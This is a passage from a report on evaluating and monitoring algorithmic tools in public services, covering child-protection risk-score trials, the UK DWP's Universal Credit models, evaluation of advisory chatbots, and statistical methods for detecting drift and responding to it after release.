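The threshold design shows only how being flagged affects people near the threshold, not whether the tool chooses better than caseworkers did. If 300 of the office's applicants scored close to the threshold, half on each side, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

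A charity too small for any of these designs can join others that use the same tool. Ten charities with 200 clients each would bring the margin of error down to about 4 percentage points, provided they agree on one outcome and record it the same way. A small charity with more applicants than places can also allocate the places by lottery. Otherwise it has to rely on someone else's trial and check that its own staff and clients use the tool in a similar way.

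### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin used the dropout warnings described earlier for about 11 years, long enough for several year groups to finish school. The state's education department said its predictions "can lead to critical interventions" that keep pupils from dropping out. But the department gave schools no guidance on how to act on a score, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

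Without those records, an evaluator who finds little difference between pupils with and without a warning cannot tell why. Suppose 1,000 pupils score just above the threshold and get a warning, 1,000 score just below it and don't, and 20% of those without a warning drop out. If extra teaching halves a pupil's risk but schools give it to only one in ten pupils with a warning, dropout among all the warned pupils would be 19%, just one point lower. The margin of error is about 3.6 points, so the study would find no clear effect of the warnings, and a reader could wrongly conclude that extra teaching doesn't work.

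*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that school early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Both can be measured sooner than graduation, but a pupil can attend more often and still leave without a diploma. The paper also notes that a simple rule, such as a warning when a pupil's average grade falls below a set level, needs no machine learning. A trial that compares a model only with no warnings doesn't show whether the model is better than that rule.

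### Risk scores in child protection

The evidence from child protection is stronger. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a risk score in one US county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They investigate about 30%. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, based on past records the workers could already look up.

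A lottery selected which of 4,681 referrals would have a score the team could open. Opening it was voluntary, and workers did so in at least 73% of those decisions. They were free to ignore the score after seeing it.

Grimon and Mills measured the tool's success by linking the children to hospital records from across the state. The agency's own records would have been a poor measure, because an agency finds abuse mainly in the families it investigates. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A broader index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations on average, but the tool helped most with the worst 1% of cases. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

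An accuracy test would not have predicted how the tool achieved this. The teams investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that with the score, they did not have to search through family histories and could give more attention to what it omitted, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

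The evidence on equality is weaker. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but none of these changes was statistically significant by the usual standard. When teams had the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no rise in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the study could have missed a real rise.

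Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The trial is not fully independent, because Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, also co-leads the research programme that the trial belongs to. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the score alone decided. The conclusion that workers with the score do better than the score alone therefore depends on statistical estimates rather than a randomised comparison.

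*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. But later reports are a less independent measure than hospital admissions, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family who might be reported.

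Both trials show that a score can make children safer, but the burden on families differed. In the first county, there was no overall increase in investigations or services. In the second, more children were removed from their homes. An agency that adopts a similar tool cannot assume it will get the first county's result, and should count removals as well as injuries.

Staff may also use only part of a tool's output. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, who had a similar tool, focused mainly on extreme scores in their discussions. If that is common, improving a model's accuracy in the middle of its range may not change any decisions. An evaluation should therefore report results by score level as well as on average.

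### The dispute over Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its Family Screening Tool in 2016. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), it was the first predictive risk model to help child protection hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. Opponents fear that such tools will increase bias, because developers train them on the records of agencies that already treat racial groups differently.

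Defenders point to results from after the agency adopted the tool. Grimon and Mills cite evaluations by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024) that found smaller racial gaps in the agency's actions. The results for children's welfare were less clear. Both evaluations used designs close to a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the agency could have contributed. Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, co-wrote the second evaluation.

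Critics and defenders can both be right, because they often measure different things. The following figures are invented.

| Share of reports investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| The tool's recommendations, if staff always followed them | 55% | 37% | 18 points |
| Staff with the tool | 46% | 38% | 8 points |

A critic who examines a tool's recommendations finds it more biased than the staff it advises, while a defender who compares staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced finds that the gap between groups shrank. The decisions show what families experienced, but the recommendations also matter because managers could later press staff to follow the score. Neither comparison shows whether staff investigated the right children, which requires a measure of harm from outside the agency, such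 as hospital records.

The tool has also changed. The first version predicted both whether someone would report the child again and whether the agency would remove the child from home, but later versions predict only removal. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it made this change because a high score for a repeat report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is probably closer to serious harm, but it is the agency's decision and can reflect its staff's biases. An evaluation of the first version also provides little evidence about the fairness of later versions.

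### Four levels for chatbots and advisers

A chatbot usually has no score or threshold, and its users can ignore it. The Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, released in April 2026, sets out a sequence of tests for such tools. The Center for Global Development, one of its publishers, brought together 30 experts in computer science, economics, gender studies and development to agree on the tests. Technical teams had tended to test the product but overlook its effect on people's lives, and impact evaluators had often neglected the technology.

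The Center for Global Development illustrates the Playbook with FarmerChat, Digital Green's farming advice tool. The examples below show what each level could involve for FarmerChat and for a chatbot that advises benefit applicants.

| Level | Question | FarmerChat | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI perform as intended? | Is its advice on a crop disease correct? | Does it give the right rule for this applicant? |
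| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Do farmers return with new questions? | Do applicants get as far as an answer? |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | Do farmers treat the disease differently? | Do applicants send the right documents? |
| 4. Impact | Do people's lives improve? | Do harvests or incomes rise? | Do more eligible people get paid? |

A tool can do well at one level of evaluation and still benefit few people. Suppose the office offers its chatbot to 1,000 applicants. If 40% use it, 90% of those get a correct answer, 30% of those act on the answer, and half of those gain a payment they would have missed, then 54 people benefit. Making every answer correct would raise that number to 60, while increasing use from 40% to 60% instead would raise it to 81. The office can estimate most of these shares from a small test and use them to decide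 what to improve before it pays for a trial.

Level 2 needs careful interpretation in a social service. Someone who gets the right answer at once has no reason to come back, so frequent use can mean the answers are confusing.

People disagree about when level 4 should come. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match the tests they require to a product's stage of development and to avoid asking for impact evaluations too early. This makes sense for a product that changes every month. A year-long trial could end up evaluating a version that no longer exists, using money that a small nonprofit could have spent on fixing obvious faults.

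One reason to run a trial early is that waiting can make it impossible. Once every office uses a tool, no comparison group remains, and managers who have paid for the tool have little reason to create one. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho argues that due process in the US requires evaluation. He finds this requirement implicit in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The Court made the procedure people are owed depend partly on the risk of a wrong decision, which an agency cannot know if it has never measured its tool's errors.

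The better time to start a trial depends mostly on whether people can refuse the tool. A farmer who doubts FarmerChat can ask a neighbour, so Digital Green can reasonably work through the first three levels before it pays for a trial. A benefit claimant cannot decline an investigation, and a tool that selects claimants for investigation affects them from its first day of live use. The comparison should therefore start that day too, even if it begins with a few hundred cases. Later versions of the tool can join the same lottery, so the office can compare them without starting again.

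The Playbook's publishers seem to expect some of this to change. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice*, which draws on how organisations evaluate their tools, describes the Playbook as a living document.

### The UK's test on Universal Credit reviews

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The DWP said the model would only help select cases and that staff would make all decisions. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews check whether claimants receive the correct amount and can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud.

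The DWP's public statements need close reading. In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures he had requested.

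Yet the DWP has used a machine learning model since 2021 to flag requests for advances, which are loans that tide people over until their first payment. The department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that an employee approves or declines the requests the model rates as high risk. This record and the October answer can both be true, because a request for an advance is not a claim and an employee's check may not count as a fraud investigation. The answer's wording could also cover a model that selects claims for review. An outsider who read only the October answer might conclude that no model helps decide whom the department checks.

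The advances model is the best guide to what the DWP might publish about the new one. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it tested, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the public learned of the analysis through a freedom of information request. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded the DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

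DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups on two measures for the year to March 2025: the share of advance requests the model flagged, and the share of those flags that led an employee to refuse the advance. The DWP considers it a good sign if a group is higher on both, as people under 35 were. The model flagged some other age groups more often even though their flags led to refusal less often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although flags led to refusal equally often for both.

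The department acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it, but still had minimal concerns about discrimination. The department tested only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions.

Even complete data on these two measures would not show whether the model treats groups equally. Suppose a model flags 2% of UK nationals and 4% of other people, and 30% of the flags are correct in both groups.

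| | UK nationals | Others, if fraud is equally common | Others, if fraud is twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fraud rate | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Flagged | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Flags that are right | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of fraud detected | 40% | 80% | 40% |

In the middle column, the model catches twice as large a share of fraud among non-UK nationals as among UK nationals, and sends twice as many innocent people for a check. In the last column, the higher rate of flags reflects a higher rate of fraud. The DWP's two measures have the same values in both columns.

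A random sample makes it possible to tell these situations apart, and the DWP already draws one. Employees receive a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen requests without knowing which are which. This is good practice because it keeps the model's flags from influencing their judgment. The department uses the sample to report that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. If it also published the sample's results by nationality and age, outsiders could estimate how common fraud is in each group. About 2,000 random cases per group would usually be enough to distinguish a fraud rate of 1.5% from one of 3%.

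The ratio of three also doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The ratio would be three if 15% of flagged cases and 5% of randomly sampled cases were fraud, or if the figures were 60% and 20%.

The savings show why a comparison group matters. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had put suspected fraud in advances at £98 million to £147 million over about 18 months. By 2024–25 the estimate was between zero and £60 million a year. An evaluator who compared only the figures before and after might credit the model with much of that fall. But in a letter to MPs, the DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refused requests, and that its other controls had prevented far more. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, could not establish whether the model had saved more than it cost.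 The DWP's savings figure would also include any advances that employees wrongly refused to people entitled to them.

For the new test on reviews, outsiders would need the DWP to publish at least the following:

- what the model predicts, since a model trained to find fraud or overpayments may never select people whom the department underpays;
- how many claims the model, staff and a random draw each selected, and what the reviews found in each set;
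- those results by group, with the number of people whose group is unknown;
- payments raised, lowered and stopped, with cases closed for lack of a reply counted separately;
- how long reviews took, and how many decisions changed on appeal;
- the cost of the test, and the results that would lead the department to end it.

The DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record for the advances model, including the quantity of data and how it was collected, because it believes the details could help fraudsters. That argument has some force for a list of inputs or a threshold, but much less for a count of how many people a review left no worse off, since nobody can use that count to evade a review. There is also a precedent for reporting on performance. In its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the DWP told MPs about an effectiveness assessment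 of the advances model.

Private assurances are a poor substitute for published evidence. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited the department, saw classified information and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the advances model, but it could not publish the details. Its finding is consistent with the higher rate of flags for non-UK nationals, because other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, but doesn't explain that rate.

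The department can run a good test. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* found in October 2026 that the department pilots and refines new methods before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently.

### Consent, complaints and the people under review

Medical researchers normally ask patients for consent before a trial, but social services often can't do the same. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, families whom the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so asking for consent would have caused alarm. A benefit claimant who fears losing money also isn't free to refuse. An office can still tell the public about the trial, have an ethics committee review it, and agree beforehand on what harm would stop it. Each group should also receive at least the service that existed before. If a tool is optional,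 like an advice chatbot, the office can ask for consent and hold the lottery among those who agree, with a human adviser for everyone else. The result will then apply to people willing to use a chatbot, who may be younger or more confident than the rest.

Money recovered is a poor measure of how a review affects people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant, whom it calls Jane. Her first review ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. Judged by money recovered, that would count as a success, but an independent examiner later found that the DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. The DWP started another review within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and a third in November 2026, despite her doctor's warnings about her mental health. The report does not link her reviews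 to an AI model, but a model that selects claims could pick the same person repeatedly, so a trial should count repeat reviews and record serious distress.

Complaints can reveal such harm, but a low number of complaints doesn't show that there is little harm. The DWP misplaced one of Jane's complaints. Claimants can appeal against a decision in the usual way, but they have no separate process for challenging the advances model, and the employee who decides doesn't know that the model flagged the request. Hiding the flag from employees makes the evaluation more reliable, but it also means that nobody records a complaint as being about the model. The department can solve most of this problem while still hiding the flag if it records how it selected each case and later matches complaints to those records. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people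 should know when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them, because they need that information to exercise their rights. The department could tell them after the employee has decided.

Interviews can identify harms that nobody thought to measure. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a Universal Credit review. Twenty-two interviews can't show how common a problem is. Even if the 22 had been a random sample and none had mentioned a particular harm, it could still affect about 13% of people under review. It is therefore best to hold the interviews before a trial begins, so that the trial can measure the harms people describe. The interviews should include some people who dropped their claims, because they will be missing from the office's records of completed reviews.

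## Monitoring a released tool for drift

A trial shows how a tool worked at the time. Afterwards, different people may apply, a rule may change, or the supplier may replace the model. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between men and women shrank considerably within five years. Monitoring means measuring a tool repeatedly after release so that staff notice such changes early.

### What can change, and when it shows

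Drift can affect the tool's inputs, how common the outcome is, or the relation between inputs and outcome. Drift in the inputs is the easiest to see, because the office has the applications long before it knows which of them contain errors.

| What changes | Example at the benefits office | Visible before the true outcomes arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More self-employed people apply | Yes, in the applications and often in the scores |
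| How common errors are | A confusing new form doubles the error rate | Only indirectly, if the scores also move |
| Relation between inputs and errors | A new rule turns a correct answer about housing costs into an error | No |

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and outputs "real drift". Virtual drift can still do harm, because the tool may have learned from few cases like the new ones. Either kind can appear suddenly, build up slowly or recur, for example every winter.

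A change in how common errors are can look like a new bias. Suppose the office's tool flags 60% of applications with errors and 5% of sound ones, in both groups. If 10% of applications in each group have errors, the tool flags 10.5% of each group. If that share rises to 20% in group B, the tool flags 16% of B, about 1.5 times the rate for A, although nobody has changed the model and its false positive rate is still 5%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) explains that as long as faulty and sound applications in each group keep looking as they did, the tool's false positive and false negative rates stay the same, but its selection rates do not. An auditor who watches only selection rates could not tell this change from a tool that had become worse at judging group B.

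### The population stability index

Banks have long monitored credit scores with the *population stability index*, which measures how far a distribution has moved from a reference distribution. The analyst sorts the scores into bands and calculates the share of cases in each band, then and now:

index = sum over all bands of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

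Suppose that in the reference year, 50% of the benefits office's applications in each group had low scores, 30% had middle scores and 20% had high scores. A year later, these shares are the same in group A but have changed in group B.

| | Low | Middle | High | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference year, both groups | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Group A now | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Group B now | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.55 |
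| All applicants now | 44% | 30% | 26% | 0.02 |

For group B, the low band adds (0.2 − 0.5) × ln(0.2 / 0.5), or 0.275. The high band adds the same amount, and the middle band adds nothing.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a large change. The overall index of 0.02 would therefore raise no alarm, even though group B's index is more than twice the 0.25 threshold. Group B makes up only a fifth of applicants, so group A's unchanged scores hide most of the change in group B's. An office that monitors for fairness has to calculate the index separately for each group.

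The customary levels have little theory behind them and are the same regardless of the number of cases or bands, although both affect how far the index moves by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that when nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods.

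With three bands and 10,000 applications in each year, chance pushes the index above about 0.0012 only 5% of the time. The overall figure of 0.02 is about 20 times that, so it reflects a real shift. In small samples the opposite error, a false alarm, is common. If an analyst compares two samples of 200 cases in ten bands, the index will exceed 0.1 about 35% of the time even if nothing has changed. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) also conclude, in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, that fixed levels indicate the need for a new model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

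Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend using their chi-square values only when the smaller sample has at least 400 cases. Group B sends in about 167 applications a month, so the office should calculate its index every quarter, when it has about 500 applications. The 5% critical value for that comparison is about 0.015.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same population. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up each set's share of cases from the lowest score to the highest and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. For group B, the totals were 50% and 80% in the reference year and are now 20% and 50%, so the largest gap is 30 points. With 2,000 applications in each year, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. The test needs values with a natural order, so it suits scores and incomes but not categories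 such as online or telephone applications.

Like the chi-square test, it picks up trivial changes when samples are large. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. This change is significant under the test.

They also suggest reporting the overlap, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding these up. At the benefits office, the overlap is 94% for all applicants and 70% for group B. A manager with no statistical training can understand this figure, and it does not grow or shrink just because the office has more cases. Neither the overlap nor the index measures harm, so the office should also report that group B is now 2.5 times as likely as group A to get a high score.

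### Detectors that run continuously

A quarterly comparison can miss a sudden change for up to three months. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, checks after every case. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the analyst does not have to guess how quickly change will come. It works in three steps:

1. Add the newest value to a window of recent values.
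2. Try different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit, report drift and discard the older part. Otherwise let the window grow.

In the simplest version,

limit = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ caps the chance of a false alarm at each step. Suppose the office records a 1 for each high score and a 0 for any other, sets δ to 0.05, and has a year of earlier cases in the window. If the share of high scores in group B jumps from 20% to 50%, ADWIN needs about 70 new applications from B to detect it, which takes about two weeks. For all applicants together, the share rises only from 20% to 26%, and detection takes about 2,400 applications, or nearly three months.

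Detectors of this type usually track the model's errors, which requires true outcomes. But *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that ADWIN accepts any numerical input, so the office can run ADWIN on scores while waiting for the outcomes.

### Reference period, window and alarm level

The reference period should be one in which someone has checked that the tool worked, such as the year of the trial. If applications vary with the season, a full year is best. If a full year isn't available, the office should compare the same months, such as January with an earlier January.

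The reference also has to stay fixed. Suppose group B's move to higher scores, a total of 0.55, took three years in 12 equal quarterly steps. If the office compared each quarter with the one before, the index would never exceed 0.005 and no alarm would sound.

A short window reacts faster but contains more noise, so the office might run ADWIN continuously for sudden changes and the index every quarter for slow ones. The alarm level should depend on how the office responds to an alarm. It can be low if an analyst only spends a morning looking at the data, but stopping the tool needs much stronger evidence.

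### Four traps

Many teams use the training data as the reference because they already have it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that this is misleading if the training data does not describe the real population. Group B made up 33.3% of the benefits office's investigated cases but 20% of applicants. Measured against those cases, applicants in an ordinary year would have an index of 0.09 for group membership, close to the alarm level, although nothing had changed. If B's share of applicants rose to a third, the index would fall to zero.

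Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose using an outside reference, such as census figures for the people a tool could affect, but differences from that reference can be hard to interpret. In one hiring tool's published audit, Asian men made up 36% of candidates, compared with about 3% of the US working-age population. The jobs on offer could explain much of that difference, as could where the candidates lived, which the audit did not report.

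Outcomes can also arrive late, or only for some cases. A bank may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Suppose an investigation at the benefits office takes one month if the application is sound and four months if it contains an error. The newest month's closed cases would then contain no errors, and the tool would appear to have stopped working. Comparing groups of cases at the same age, such as January's and April's, each after four months, avoids this problem. It doesn't help with cases nobody examines. If the new housing rule creates errors among low-scoring applications, the office will find them only through its random review sample. With 200 random cases a year, it would need about a year to notice a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%.

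Staff can change the outcome the office is monitoring by acting on the tool's scores, just as a dropout warning can look mistaken because extra teaching kept the student in school. If caseworkers start telephoning high-scoring applicants to help them correct their forms, investigators will find fewer errors and the tool will seem less precise. The office should log the date and result of each call so that an analyst can tell whether the calls are working or the model is failing.

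Repeated testing is the fourth trap. If the office tests 15 inputs for two groups every quarter at the 5% level, it will get about six false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one in a given quarter is about 79% if the tests are independent. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will start to ignore alarms. Dividing the 5% by the year's 120 tests raises group B's quarterly alarm level for a three-band index from 0.015 to about 0.039. That is still far below 0.55, so the correction would not hide the shift here, though it could hide a smaller one. ADWIN's formula already allows for the many splits it tries.

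### Drift in property taxes and surgical risk

In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied real home valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county sets each home's taxable value, then usually keeps it for three years while prices change. It had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. The county began using a new machine learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

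Liu measured unfairness by how steeply the ratio of taxable value to sale price falls as price rises. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017, so if one home sold for twice as much as another, the county valued it at a 27% smaller share of its price. The system then became fairer without anyone changing it. The slope moved to −0.38, or 23%, while the 2017 values were still in force, because prices had risen faster in cheap neighbourhoods and made their old valuations less excessive.

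The new model removed about half of the bias against cheap homes in Chicago and cut the average error there from 40% to 28%, but it had no detectable effect on the slope in the south. Part of the bias there had already gone, and in 2023 prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest. The model was trained on data from the boom, so its values for those neighbourhoods were too high from the start.

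The estimates are uncertain because they compare only three areas. The Chicago effect is significant at the 5% level in one version of Liu's preferred analysis (p = 0.03) but not in another (p = 0.08). Even so, the southern slope changed by nearly a fifth before any revaluation. Liu concludes that audits should be timed by changes in the market rather than by the calendar, and notes that the EU's monitoring duty doesn't specify what should trigger a review. For a benefits office, suitable triggers would be a new rule, a new form or a jump in applications from one group. The office should also schedule regular reviews, because some causes of drift can't be seen in advance.

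Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested whether updating a model keeps it fair. They had records of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans and built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They trained the models on data from 2013 and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever ADWIN detected that predicted risks no longer matched actual rates among all patients.

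The fixed models were more accurate for women than for men at the start, and that gap grew for all three outcomes. Updates returned the gap almost to its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The fixed pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. Updates helped both groups but did not narrow the resulting gap.

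A gap between men and women can also narrow because a model gets worse for one group. When the pneumonia model was left unchanged, its predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating the model mostly helped men and reopened the gap. Men had 91% of the operations, and the detector monitored all patients together, so it responded mainly to the model's performance for men. Hospitals never used these models, so the study cannot show how drift affected care.

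### When the supplier changes the tool

A supplier can change a tool overnight while its users and their questions stay the same. For example, the US National Eating Disorders Association offered the public Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had written its original answers in advance. In May 2023, users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie counting and weight loss, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the association took it offline.

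The supplier, Cass, said it had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in an upgrade the year before. The association said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it, while Cass said the contract covered the upgrade. Either way, earlier tests of the scripted chatbot no longer applied to the one people were using. To catch the problem, someone would have had to send the chatbot a fixed set of risky questions after each upgrade and read the replies. A drift test on users' questions would not have helped, because the change was in the answers.

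The benefits office can replay old inputs through its scoring tool, as an auditor can with a language model. If the tool is supposed to be fixed, last year's applications from group B should still split 50/30/20 when the office scores them again. The test works only if staff send the old data in the same format, so they should check whether a new online form records answers differently.

The contract should require the supplier to announce every change in advance, keep the previous version available and identify which version produced each score. Without those terms, the office can detect a change but may not be able to reverse it.

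### What practitioners lack

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). For the report, NIST staff held three workshops with officials, companies and researchers, and reviewed 87 papers. Workshop participants agreed that monitoring is necessary but described few trusted methods for it.

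Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, which baseline to use and how large a deviation should trigger action. True outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable, and monitoring a tool for years requires extra logging. The report does not answer one participant's question about how monitoring for drift changes when an organisation acts quickly on what it finds, which is the problem with the caseworkers' telephone calls.

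The paper lists research on feedback loops between people and AI as a gap, and one participant described these loops as something "we're not thinking about enough". It uses the term more broadly than most research on bias does. The term covers changes in how people behave once they use a system, but also using customers' comments to adjust a model and comparing results after release with earlier tests. An organisation could therefore collect plenty of user feedback without checking whether its tool distorts its own future data.

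Participants also struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to see what outside products did with their data. Some did not know what to do when monitoring found an anomaly, or who was responsible for fixing it. NIST's short summary, *New Report*, also lists the shortage of qualified staff and the question of how often to monitor.

The report collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is. It also concentrates on generative AI, where statistics such as the stability index are harder to apply. Still, a benefits office could settle some of these questions before release, especially who acts on an alarm.

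### A response plan

The plan should name one person, and a deputy, who can stop the tool without asking the supplier. It should also say what action to take in response to each kind of evidence.

| What the office finds | What it does with the tool | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| One group's scores have shifted for unknown reasons | Keeps using it for a fixed, short period while staff look for the cause | The manager responsible for the tool, and the supplier |
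| Old applications get different scores without notice | Rolls back to the last version it tested | The same people, and the head of investigations |
| Flags for one group have become clearly less reliable | Pauses it and picks cases at random | The director, the regulator if the law requires it, and the people affected |
| Repairs fail, or the tool does no better than random selection | Withdraws it | Applicants and the public |

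The office can check whether group B's new scores are justified by investigating 100 randomly chosen high-scoring applications from each group as part of its usual 1,200. Suppose 30 of the 100 from A contain errors. If about 30 from B do too, errors have probably become more common in B, because that rate would mean about 300 errors among B's 1,000 high-scoring applications, and the whole group used to have 200. The tool may then be working as intended, and the office should look for the cause of the errors. If only 14 from B contain errors, the gap of 16 points is larger than the 11 or 12 that chance would usually explain. The tool has become less reliable for B, and the office should pause it.

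Pausing a tool requires a fallback that staff can start using the same day. The benefits office can return to random selection, but a hospital may have no substitute. Davis and colleagues recount that early in the coronavirus pandemic, alerts from a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose by 43%, and the model's users temporarily switched it off. With the model off, staff need another way to recognise sepsis.

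Rolling back helps only if the model caused the fault. If a new form or rule caused it, the old version will make the same mistakes. Rolling back also doesn't help people the tool has already harmed, so the office should use its decision log to find everyone the tool flagged since the drift began, reopen doubtful cases and correct any payments.

Many drift detectors come with an automatic remedy. In the general procedure Khan and Sadaoui describe, the system retrains the model on recent cases as soon as it detects drift. This is reasonable if the recent labels are complete and correct, but the benefits office has labels only for the applications it investigated.

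Suppose the office chooses its 1,200 investigations at random from the high-scoring applications. Before the drift, 30% of those investigated in each group contained errors, so the office found 288 errors in A and 72 in B, or 3.6% of each group's applications. After the drift, more of B's applications have high scores, so B's investigations rise from 240 to about 462, but only 14% of them now uncover an error. The office finds about 222 errors in A and 65 in B. If it counts unexamined applications as correct, the recorded error rate is 2.8% for A and 3.2% for B, while the true rate is still 10% for both. Automatic retraining would make the tool rate group B as riskier, just when its scores for B had become less reliable, and would send still more of B's applications to investigators.

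A person should therefore approve each retrained version after comparing it with the old one on the same random cases, separately for each group. Ceross and Zhu (2026) caution in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that even this comparison can mislead. In some of their controlled examples, the estimated range correctly indicated that an update had widened a gap but often did not include the true size of the change. They recommend deciding in advance how large a change has to be to count, and using a statistical method that suits how the cases were drawn. If the office has too few random cases to meet that standard, it should keep the tool paused until it collects more.
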